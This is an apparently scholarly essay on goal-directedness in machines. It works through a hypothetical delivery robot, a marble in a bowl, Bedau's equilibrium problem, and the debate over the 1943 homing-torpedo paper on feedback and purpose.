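# What it would take for a machine to have a goal

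## What we are asking when we ask whether a machine has a goal

In everyday speech a goal is an outcome that someone wants and works to bring about. Engineers, biologists and philosophers also use the word for things that may not want anything, such as a missile, a kidney, a chess program or a language model repairing software. People have long disputed whether the word means the same thing in all these cases, and whether it is literally true of any of them. The modern dispute dates from the 1940s, when machines had begun to behave a little like hunting animals, as Tugby recounts in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), and philosophers asked what a heat-seeking missile and a falcon chasing its prey might have in common. The usual name for what they might share is goal-directedness, which means behaving or being organised in a way that tends to bring about a particular condition. That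 condition is the goal state, whether or not the system ever reaches it.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked in *The Society of Mind* (1986) what would have to be going on inside a machine for it to seem to be after something, and to keep after it with "persistence, and directedness". The book explains minds as the joint work of many small processes with no minds of their own. Section 7.8, where Minsky asks the question, opens with a warning that talk of goals mixes "a thousand meanings in one word". He then describes what people expect of a goal-driven system. It does not seem to react directly to what it meets. It uses, avoids or ignores whatever it comes across, as though it were concerned with something else that doesn't exist yet. When an obstacle diverts it, it seems to try to remove the obstacle, go around it or turn it to advantage.

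For someone hurrying to catch a train, that goal makes a taxi useful, a puddle an obstacle and a statue irrelevant, even though the train has not yet arrived. Someone strolling to the pub would sort the same things differently. An automatic door, by contrast, opens for whatever comes near it, and we can explain why by mentioning only the door and the passer-by.

Minsky carefully uses "seems" and "as though" to describe what an onlooker notices, but the question is about machinery. His own candidate was the difference-engine, a machine that holds a description of a wanted situation and acts to reduce the difference between that and the actual one. Some other candidates hold no description of anything.

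### An end that does not exist yet

Catching the train explains the hurrying, but it happens later, and causes come before their effects. If a future outcome really explains present behaviour, it seems that the outcome must cause the behaviour backwards in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes this as one of four standing complaints about purpose-talk in biology that the biologist Ernst Mayr identified. The other three are that such talk assumes a special life-force, conflicts with mechanical explanation, and attributes minds to things that have none.

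Explaining something by its end does not require a future event to cause an earlier one, because, as Tugby points out in *Teleology*, the end need never come about. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. In that case there is no future cutting to act as a cause, so the knife must have its function because of a capability it has now. The same reasoning applies to searches for things that do not exist. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, repeat the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of the Holy Grail. People have organised journeys to find it, but no Grail, past or future, caused those journeys.

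The cause of an action must be something present, and in humans the obvious candidate is a thought. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a report in developmental psychology, describes two stages in explaining an action by a desire. An observer first relates the behaviour to a future state that would make it sensible, then credits the actor with a representation of that state. The future state can't cause the behaviour, but the representation can, because it exists now. Minsky gives a similar account of machines in a later book, *The Emotion Machine*, where a process with an aim starts from a description of "a certain possible future situation". When a system uses such a description to choose its actions, the description is a goal representation.

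Something other than a representation of the goal could be the present cause of goal-directed behavior. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) interprets a goal as an attractor, meaning a state or set of states toward which a system's own dynamics carry it from many different starting conditions. Heylighen adds that the attractor must lie far from equilibrium, so the system has to keep drawing on a supply of energy to stay there, as a living body does. On this account, the cause is the way the whole system works, and no part of the system needs to represent the goal. Much of the disagreement over machines is about whether having such an attractor is enough to have a goal.

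### Six meanings of "goal"

Suppose a firm sells a wheeled robot that carries parcels around a university campus. If someone asks what the robot's goal is, the answer could be about at least six things.

- *The designer's purpose.* The firm built the robot so that parcels reach the right people and the university renews its contract.
- *The user's instruction.* A chemist puts a box of samples in the robot and types "take this to Dr Osei's office".
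- *The rewarded quantity.* Before the sale, engineers trained the robot's policy, the network that turns camera images and position into wheel movements, on simulated campuses. The reward, a number that the training process used to strengthen some actions over others, was one point for every metre gained toward the delivery address in a straight line, minus one for every metre lost, minus a large penalty for hitting anything.
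- *The state it tends toward.* This is wherever the robot in fact ends up, time after time, from different starting places.
- *The stored description.* The robot's memory holds the coordinates of the delivery address, and the policy reads them at every step.
- *The ascribed aim.* This is whatever a passer-by, having watched the robot for a while, takes it to be after.

These usually agree so closely that nobody separates them. But suppose Dr Osei moved to another building last week, the campus directory still lists the old one, and a groundskeeper has locked the gate in front of it. The robot starts 600 metres away, drives to the fence 40 metres short of the old entrance, and stops beside a bicycle shed. When students roll it down the path for fun, it comes back. A gardener who has seen this four times concludes that the robot likes the shade.

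Each item on the list now picks out something different. The designer's purpose is for Dr Osei to have the samples. The instruction, as the chemist meant it, refers to the new office, which the robot never approached. The coordinates in memory are those of the old entrance. This afternoon the robot tends toward a patch of gravel by a fence, and the gardener takes its aim to be shade.

The rewarded quantity is the least intuitive of the six. Stopping at the fence would have scored 560 points in training. Turning round, driving away from the address and coming in by the open east gate would have lost points at first but finished on 600. The detour is therefore better by the training measure, but the robot does not take it, because no simulated campus had a locked gate and the policy never learned to make such a detour. Points were also awarded only during training, and the robot now contains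 only what that training produced.

Each of these meanings has defenders who consider it the real one, or at least a serious candidate. Makers' intentions are the natural first choice for an artefact, but Tugby reports that theorists who locate goals in a system's own organisation reject them as neither necessary nor sufficient. A self-correcting machine that came together by accident could still be goal-directed, and a weapon could, against its designer's wishes, have exactly the organisation needed to hunt down innocent people. The LessWrong essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that the Department of Homeland Security might have programmed to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. It argues that attributing the goal of minimising blue to the robot itself confuses levels, because the department had a goal and the robot merely executes behaviour.

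Reward is a stronger candidate for a machine's goal in machine learning, where many researchers accept the "reward hypothesis" that any goal can be expressed as maximizing some numerical reward over time. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that a reward is never a neutral statement of a goal, because it carries its designer's assumptions about whose view counts and which trade-offs are acceptable. The campus engineers, for example, assumed without noticing that a place nearer in a straight line is also nearer by road.

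Nobody chose the patch of gravel. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes how this happens in complex artefacts, when a training distribution, a deployment context, a user's input and an infrastructure constraint, each with a separate history, intersect and produce an outcome that no one aimed at. It would be odd to call such an outcome anybody's purpose, but it is still what the robot does, and anyone trying to get past the bicycle shed needs to know about it.

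Specialists also mix these meanings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, considers the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. One participant said the harm came from "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another counted any harmful action outside human intention as pursuing a goal, even if the system only simulates language. A third used "AI goal" for a subtask on a checklist that an AI system had written for itself while doing a job for a human. These participants may disagree about very little, since the first is asking where the aim came from, the second is attributing an aim based on behaviour, and the third is pointing to a stored description.

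The word "agent" is no better defined. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. Under OpenAI's, agents accomplish tasks "on your behalf", so the user's instruction is part of the concept. Anthropic's is based on a language model directing its own processes and tool use, and does not specify whose aim the process serves.

### Judging from behaviour

Two of the six meanings, the state a system tends toward and the aim an observer ascribes, depend on watching what the system does. Philosophers' standard terms for what to look for are plasticity and persistence, which Tugby defines most clearly. A system shows plasticity with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It shows persistence if it compensates for disturbances and so stays on course for the outcome. A disturbance is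 anything that would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated. A student who rolls the robot ten metres down the path creates a disturbance, but a pigeon that flies off before the robot arrives does not, because the robot has nothing to compensate for.

Lee and McShea illustrate plasticity and persistence with a student walking to a lecture. The student can get there from the dining hall or the dorm, which is plasticity, and walks on after stopping to greet a friend, which is persistence. Lee and McShea also argue that a system can have more or less of each. The two are partly independent, so goal-directedness may be a matter of degree along more than one scale.

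Both terms are defined with respect to some outcome. The robot by the shed is plastic and persistent with respect to the patch of gravel, and on other days with respect to the delivery address. The gravel may be this afternoon's goal, or the address may still be the goal and a locked gate more than the robot can handle. The definitions allow either reading, because persistence only ever holds within some range of disturbances. Scheffler raised the same difficulty with a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching fits a cat that is after a mouse, but also one that is after a bird. The obvious remedy, which Tugby discusses and finds hard to state without counterexamples, is to ask what the system would do if things were different. If someone unlocked the gate and the robot rolled through and stopped at the old entrance, that would show the gardener was wrong about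 the shade.

The gardener was unknowingly using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance, which treats a thing as a rational agent. One works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to desire, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) contrasts this with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's make-up. The design stance ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, that assumption fails and one has to return to physics. In Dennett's example of the intentional stance, an opponent predicts that a chess computer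 will not take a knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook and does not want that to happen, a prediction few opponents could make from the computer's circuitry.

For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense, with no further fact about its insides left to settle. The shade theory does badly by that standard, because it yields only one good prediction, that the robot will come back, and it fails as soon as the gate opens or the sun moves. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, objects to accounts that make goals depend on someone taking an interest, since there are surely undiscovered forms of life whose goals nobody cares about. Dennett can agree, because his standard requires only that the strategy would work, whether or not anyone is there to use it.

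In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that several goal ascriptions can predict a system's behaviour equally well. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win by some margin may play the same match, and observation can't distinguish two goals that never lead to different behaviour. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a chosen model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. That seems too strong for the robot, where opening a gate settles a real disagreement, but about right for finer questions, such as whether the robot is trying to reach the old entrance or the doorstep nearest to it.

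Looking inside the machine would help, because its memory contains the coordinates. But the coordinates identify an entrance only together with a map, and Dr Osei's office only together with a directory, which is out of date. Rajcic and Søgaard argue more generally that a goal need not lie wholly within the system that has it.

### Three questions for any machine

We can ask the same few questions about a thermostat, a game-playing network or a language model that we asked about the delivery robot.

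1. What stands for the end before the system reaches it? It might be a signal arriving from a target, a number on a dial, a written description, or a pattern of activity in a network that researchers have to dig out. It might also be nothing.

2. What happens under interference? Block the system, push it off course, move the target or take the target away, and see whether it compensates. See how it stops, too. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require of genuinely purposive behaviour that it end in a meaningful way: by registering success and moving on, by persisting in a manner sensitive to the goal, or by abandoning the attempt coherently.

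3. Which meaning of "goal" fits? More than one may, and a system can fit one of them perfectly and another not at all.

A pair of coordinates represents the robot's goal. The robot recovers from a push but not from a locked gate, and by midnight it is still beside the shed with a flat battery, having neither delivered the box nor given up. Defining a goal as a stored description fits the robot on most days, but defining it as the state the robot tends toward predicts more about that one afternoon.

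## A marble in a bowl, which returns to one place without aiming at it

The least demanding of the six meanings of "goal" is the state a system tends toward, and a marble in a smooth round bowl has a goal in this sense. A marble released anywhere on the inside ends up at the bottom. If someone then flicks it, it rolls back and forth and settles in the same place. It therefore shows both plasticity and persistence, yet hardly anyone believes that a marble has a goal.

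### How the marble gets there

The marble's energy has two parts:

*E* = *mgh* + *K*

Here *m* is the marble's mass, *g* the strength of gravity, *h* the marble's height above the lowest point of the bowl, and *K* the energy of its motion, which is zero when the marble is still.

Suppose someone releases the marble from rest, five centimetres up. All its energy is then in its height. Gravity pulls it down the sloping wall, and *K* grows as *h* shrinks. The marble is moving fastest at the bottom, so it continues up the far side until *K* reaches zero. Without friction or air drag, it would climb back to five centimetres every time. In a real bowl, these forces turn some of its energy into heat on every crossing. If the marble loses a tenth of its energy each time, it climbs to 4.5 centimetres, then to 4.05, and after twenty crossings to about six millimetres. Its total energy can only fall,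 and a marble with no energy left must be at rest at the bottom.

Flicking the marble adds energy, which friction then removes. A hard enough flick sends the marble over the rim and onto the floor.

The force that brings the marble back depends only on the part of the wall under it at that moment. The marble reaches the bottom because the wall slopes down to it from every side, and nothing in the marble or the bowl represents the bottom before the marble arrives.

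### The equilibrium problem

In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Bedau uses the marble to object to the systems approach. On this approach, a system has a goal if it tends to maintain some state when forces deflect it. The idea grew out of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. A standard example is a mammal's blood, which stays about 90% water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that depends on how much water the blood contains. The marble also returns to one state when something deflects it, and so does a pendulum slowing to rest. Bedau's "equilibrium problem" is to find a condition that excludes the marble and the pendulum but includes the kidneys.

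One response is to count the marble as goal-directed. Tugby is willing to say that the water and rock cycles might well be goal-directed. The LessWrong essay *The ground of optimization* defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations despite disturbances, and it accepts a ball in a valley as a weak example. Ernest Nagel, the philosopher of science whose version of the systems approach Bedau examines most closely, thought that counting such cases would make the term "goal-directed" useless, because nearly every process would qualify. That seems exaggerated, since the essay's definition excludes some ordinary physical systems. If someone moves one billiard ball a few inches while the others are in motion, they all come to rest somewhere different, and a satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in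 the new one.

Bedau has a better objection. If a goal-directed system malfunctioned, whatever state the fault led it to would automatically become its new goal. The delivery robot's goal would be the patch of gravel, and we could no longer say it had failed to reach the office.

### Nagel's independent variables

To solve this problem, Nagel required that the variables governing the system be independent. Within limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any simultaneous value of the others. The marble seems to fail this test, because its position on the wall determines the force pulling it back. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls the requirement "somewhat obscure" and interprets it as a way to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Bedau also finds it unclear which variables Nagel meant, so he tries several possibilities.

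Having at least two independent variables of any kind is not enough to make a system goal-directed. That requirement excludes the marble and the simple pendulum, but some pendulums meet it without having a goal. One is a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the local temperature, which gravity doesn't determine. Another hangs from a balloon, where air pressure controls the altitude and the altitude slightly changes the pull of gravity. Bedau adds that most real pendulums would meet the requirement, as would a marble in a bowl floating on a pond.

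But temperature and air pressure don't push the bob back to the middle, so one might count only forces that do, and require two independent ones. The rubber and balloon pendulums would then fail the test, while the kidneys and muscles would pass. Bedau responds with a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism independently pull the bob back, so it passes too. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood.

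Nagel may instead have meant that the deflecting forces must be independent of the restoring forces. None of the pendulums meets that condition, but neither do the kidneys, because the restoring forces in a system that reliably compensates for disturbances depend on the disturbance. After criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, Nagel revised the condition so that it ignores any balance the system itself brings about. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that swing outward as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. When the governor isn't connected to the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. The spread and the speed are linked only because someone joined the parts, not by a law of nature alone.

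Bedau replies that if we shatter the bowl, pushing the marble no longer produces a force that brings it back. The balance between the push and the returning force therefore depends on the bowl's structure, just as the engine's steady speed depends on how the governor is connected, so the marble passes Nagel's revised test.

The last revision Bedau considers comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, who requires that the causal connection between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature of the band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

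All these counterexamples rely on the judgement that a pendulum with a magnet under it has no goal, and someone who already accepts that the marble has one needn't agree. But they do show that anyone who denies the marble a goal needs a better reason than the number or complexity of the forces acting on it. Heylighen's requirement of a continuing energy supply looks more promising, since a marble needs no energy to lie at the bottom of a bowl. But the whirlpool in a draining bath meets that requirement, because it needs a constant flow of water, and it forms again after someone passes a hand through it. Bedau uses the whirlpool to make a different point, which is that water keeps it going but isn't good for it in the way that water is good for a plant.

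### Whether the return has to be good for something

Bedau thinks that having a goal involves value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people using the engine, but the marble's return need not benefit anything. To say that something is good for a plant is to say that it promotes the plant's own interests, which the plant has whatever anyone else thinks of it. Sticks, specks of dust and solar systems have no such interests.

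Bedau tests this idea by adding a beneficiary while leaving the marble and bowl unchanged. In one example, a creature keeps its balance with an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. In another, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to measure how stable it is. The marble rolls as it did before, but its return now has a purpose. Bedau argues that being part of a larger system can't explain the difference, because a solar system might contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

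But the marble may have gained only a function, not a goal. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. In Bedau's examples, the creature and the people have goals, and the marble is a part or tool that helps them achieve those goals. The examples don't explain what makes the creature goal-directed.

The benefit of a behaviour can also differ from its goal. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth over the day. Wright argued that experiments with artificial light could show that the goal is to keep the surrounding brightness fairly constant. Okasha suggests that the benefit is probably something that goes along with brightness, such as avoiding predators. Anyone who inferred the goal from the benefit would wrongly predict how the plankton behave under a lamp.

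Some apparently goal-directed things benefit nobody. The self-correcting machine that comes together by accident has no user and no interests of its own. Bedau grants in a note that value is necessary but not sufficient, and that the system needn't actually be valuable if an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. This allows a useless invention to have a goal, but not the accidental machine, since nobody intended anything by it. Bedau could insist that the machine only behaves as if it had a goal, but people who judge by the machine's organisation will see no reason to agree.

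Okasha also thinks the systems approach has failed, but sees two alternatives. Goal-directed processes may share an inner state that represents the end and helps to bring it about. Or we may group them together only because they all remind us of someone acting on purpose. People readily see purposes where there are none, and in *Intentions and Goals* Minsky notes that we talk this way about objects that are hard to control, such as a car that seems determined not to start. On either view, the marble has no goal of its own, and Okasha can explain why without appealing to value. But if a goal requires a representation, a tadpole's growth into a frog is goal-directed only if something in the tadpole, presumably its genes, represents the adult frog, and that is controversial.

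### Romeo and the iron filings

Representing an end might help a system move away from that end temporarily in order to reach it, which the marble can't do. Suppose the bowl has a dip in its side, three centimetres above the bottom, with a lip half a centimetre high. A slow marble that rolls into the dip stays there. It would have to climb half a centimetre before it could fall three and a half to the bottom, but it has no energy left for the climb, and every slope around it leads back into the dip.

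If a marble stops at a low point above the bottom, we could say that it failed to reach the bottom or that it was only heading for the nearest low point. *The ground of optimization* takes the second view and treats every local low point in a valley as a target. The essay also considers a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, gravity holds the ball against it, but a sufficiently intelligent robot moves the ball over it. The robot is also easier to redirect than the ball. Changing a few of its memory cells could make it take the ball to the highest point instead, while an equally small change to the ball and valley generally wouldn't send the ball somewhere else.

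The American psychologist William James drew a similar contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go round the edge. Romeo is drawn to Juliet as the filings are to the magnet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he soon climbs it or finds another way. Similarly, air bubbles rising from the bottom of a pail of water lodge inside an inverted, water-filled jar, while a frog explores until it swims back down and gets out under the rim. Romeo can change his path indefinitely to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block them.

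By this standard, the delivery robot that stopped at the fence behaved like the filings, even though it had its destination's coordinates in memory. Storing a description of the end state isn't enough if the system can't use it to find another route.

James took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means as the mark of a mind, and thought that an intelligent agent's idea of the end helps determine what it does. But some of the experiments he describes make it doubtful that taking a detour requires such an idea. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres would often swim down and out from under an inverted glass. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and if the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left. Some of James's contemporaries inferred that even the frog's spinal cord acts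 for a purpose, but it is at least as reasonable to infer that fairly simple machinery can switch to a different means.

Okasha's more recent example is the *Portia* spider, which makes long detours while hunting, even when they take its prey out of sight, and appears to plan the route beforehand. Experiments indicate that it follows a simple rule based on whether horizontal lines are in view. Even the marble can get out of the dip if someone shakes the bowl gently, since a small bounce can carry it over the lip but only a much larger one would bring it back. Getting round an obstacle is therefore good evidence that a system isn't confined to one path, but weak evidence that it represents where it is going.

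### The ball that reduces its own energy

In *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky describes a ball that seems to try to get around obstacles as it rolls down a slope. Someone who didn't know about gravity might think its goal was to move down. Minsky compares the ball with Builder, a collection of simple processes that stacks blocks into a tower and rebuilds it whenever someone knocks it down. Both are persistent, but Minsky says that having a goal also requires some image or description of the wanted state, and neither has one.

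Minsky then weakens the distinction he has just made. He says the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert showed that we can predict exactly how a ball will roll by treating it as a difference-engine that aims to lower its energy. Minsky concludes that it is futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything, because the distinction exists only in an observer's mind.

The rolling marble lacks the description that *Difference-Engines* requires of a machine with a goal; only the person predicting its movements has one. An exact prediction also takes more than "reduce your energy", which correctly identifies where the marble can come to rest but doesn't explain why it first rolls past the bottom and up the other side. If there is no friction, physicists can derive the whole path from an extremal principle, by which the actual path makes a certain total, added up along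 the way, a minimum or at least stationary. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* recounts Nagel's point that such principles let us put classical mechanics in the language of purposes, so this language can't be what sets biology apart.

A goal of this kind differs from Romeo's because the ball cannot fail to achieve it. If we put an obstacle in the way, the principle gives the path that the obstacle allows. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the difficulty with a cheese-craving stone. The stone can't move, so nothing it could do would bring it closer to the cheese. A test that only checks whether the stone does the best it can will therefore count it as a perfect cheese-seeker. They discuss the obvious correction, which is that a system can't be directed at an outcome it has no power to affect.

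In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that we can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If we describe goals as rewards, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because no other behaviour would have earned more. We need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) similarly allows that one physical system may be consistently interpreted as an agent in several ways.

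Some of these descriptions are nevertheless much better than others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of a stone falling along a parabola. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it takes that path rather than another, and Newtonian physics predicts the path more easily. A goal is the better description for the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. The paper turns this comparison into a calculation that starts with even odds between the two kinds of description and adjusts them according to how well each predicts the system's behaviour. The result depends partly on which descriptions the observer includes at the start, as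 Abel and colleagues would expect, and otherwise on what the system does.

Before Newton, people commonly thought that falling bodies and rising smoke were seeking their natural places. Nagel mentioned this in 1961 when he suggested that the line between goal-directed systems and others may not always have an objective basis. In the marble's case, the choice between descriptions is easy. If it were trying to reach the bottom of the bowl, we would expect it to find a way out of the dip, and it doesn't.

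## The target-seeking torpedo, which steers toward something that may not be there

The slope under the marble determines where it rolls, so the marble can't get out of the dip. A torpedo that homes in on the noise of a ship's engines responds to something much further away. It has its own motor and rudder, and sound from the ship controls the rudder. If a current pushes the torpedo aside, the sound arrives from a different angle and the rudder turns it back toward the ship.

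During the Second World War, machines of this kind led three researchers to argue that science had been wrong to stop talking about purpose. Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, had studied how bodies regulate themselves. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of self-correcting devices since ancient water clocks, credits the three as the first to clearly link such devices to animal behaviour.

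### Why the torpedo has a purpose and a clock does not

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) look at objects only from the outside, comparing what affects them with what they do. They count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Since that covers almost everything, they divide behaviour into kinds.

They first call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. This test offers a quick answer to the equilibrium problem because it excludes the marble, whose energy comes from whoever lifts or flicks it. But the test also makes a soaring bird passive, since the bird only controls energy that stays in the air around it, even though it may well be looking for a rabbit.

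Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as when a torpedo strikes a hull.

Some purposeful behaviour involves feedback, meaning that signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on. A snake's strike at a frog has no feedback, because it is over before a nerve signal could travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles. The snake needs a signal from the frog only beforehand, to aim. Rosenblueth and his co-authors reserve "teleological" for behaviour with feedback.

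Some feedback behaviour also involves prediction. An amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is about to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes a further order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock serves its designer's purpose and moves in an orderly way, but not toward any particular final condition. A gun's owner may have a target, but the gun works equally well when fired at random. They call the target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because reaching the target is part of how it works.

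The word "intrinsically" fits badly with a method that ignores what is inside things. A gun also follows its target if a gunner keeps re-aiming it, and from a distance nobody could tell a gun with a hidden gunner from one that aims itself. To say that the torpedo has a purpose of its own and the gun doesn't, we need to know where the correcting happens, which depends on how each is built.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they defend the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses to bring the glass to their mouth, not to contract certain muscles in a certain order. They consider that choice of purpose a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. It is harder to see what the corresponding fact about a torpedo would be, and they answer that it is feedback.

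### How the torpedo corrects its course

Positive feedback adds to whatever is already happening. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the sound loops between them, getting louder each time until it becomes a howl. In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal state drives a correction that shrinks the gap.

Suppose a torpedo is pointing 10 degrees to the right of a distant ship. It has a microphone on each side of its nose, and the difference between the two signals gives the heading error. Once a second, the torpedo turns against the error by *k* times the size of the error, so that

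new error = old error − *k* × old error = (1 − *k*) × old error

After *n* corrections, the error is 10 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ degrees. A negative error means the torpedo is pointing left of the ship.

| *k* | Heading error in degrees | What the torpedo does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Turns steadily toward the ship |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | Swings from side to side, less each time |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | Swings wider each time and misses |

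The error shrinks whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. If *k* is 1, one correction removes the error. If *k* is 2, the torpedo keeps swinging between 10 degrees right and 10 degrees left. If *k* is 2.5, the torpedo is about 114 degrees off after the sixth correction, pointing more away from the ship than toward it.

Suppose that *k* is 0.5 and the error is down to 2.5 degrees when a current knocks the torpedo another 8 degrees to the right. The error jumps to 10.5 degrees and starts halving again. The torpedo needs no information about the current to do this, only the error. Under a steady current, the torpedo keeps correcting but never points straight at the ship. If the current turns it 2 degrees to the right between corrections, the error just before each correction settles at 4 degrees, where the correction removes exactly the 2 degrees that the current adds.

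When *k* is 2.5, every correction is in the right direction but so large that it creates a bigger error than the one it removes. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light. The machine overshoots, which produces a stronger signal to turn back, so it overshoots further the other way, until it misses the light altogether. They call this inadequately damped feedback and say it has become positive for certain frequencies of oscillation, which means that it amplifies the swings it should oppose.

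They saw something very similar in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient shows no obvious problem at rest. But when the patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

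Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought scientists had abandoned the idea of purpose mainly because it seemed to require backward causation. Feedback doesn't require backward causation, because the torpedo turns in response to sound that is reaching it now. The paper defines teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by the difference between the object's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose". A fully deterministic machine can behave this way.

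### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly every step of this. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he points out that by the 1943 definition a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it are moving. The 1943 paper uses "correlation" only once and never defines it, so Taylor takes it to have its ordinary meaning, that two things stand in some mutual relationship. That makes the definition of a goal very weak, because a stone that rolls into a ditch meets it by ending up in a definite spatial relationship with the ditch.

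Taylor also imagined a torpedo pulled in by a cable that runs from its nose to the ship. The cable corrects every deviation and the torpedo hits the hull, but it seems odd to say that the torpedo is seeking the ship. The 1943 classification can exclude this torpedo as passive, since the ship supplies the energy. A torpedo that has its own motor and uses the cable only for steering would be harder to exclude.

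In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that there seemed to be "little, if anything" in their paper to which Taylor did not object, and they dismissed some of his objections as merely verbal. Their most memorable argument, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, concerns a car following a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether it is driven by a human or by suitable sensors and controls, and it may make no difference to the man trying to get out of the way.

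In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted that critics of an account of purpose should offer their own. In Taylor's account, an agent behaves purposefully when it desires something and acts in a way it believes will help bring it about. The belief can be tacit. If a chair collapses under someone, we can say they believed it would hold them, even if they had never thought about it. The desire separates the driver, who wants to hit the man, from the mechanism, which doesn't want anything. Taylor also doubted that we can identify an inanimate process's goal without tacitly relying on a human purpose, since we could call whatever state the process ends in its goal. The idea wasn't new, as the philosopher R. B. Perry had published almost the same thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

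Desire and belief can also explain the quest for the Holy Grail, but signals from the goal cannot, because a Grail that doesn't exist can't send any.

On Taylor's account, the torpedo has no purpose unless it has desires and beliefs. Someone who thinks the torpedo does have a goal therefore needs another way to deal with missing targets. A target can easily be missing, since the ship may have left before the torpedo arrives, or the sound may be a recording of engines played from a buoy.

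### The cat with no mouse

Israel Scheffler, whose examples of the Holy Grail and the cat at the mousehole appeared earlier, identified two difficulties here. One is the missing goal object: if being directed at a goal is a relationship between a system and an object, the object has to exist. When the mousehole is empty, there is no mouse in it for the cat's crouching to be related to, or to send the cat signals.

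The other difficulty is that of multiple goals. If we try to solve the problem of the missing object by no longer requiring the behaviour to reach its goal, the cat's crouching fits a bird or a bowl of cream as well as a mouse. Similarly, a torpedo circling in silent water might be seeking a warship, a ferry or a whale.

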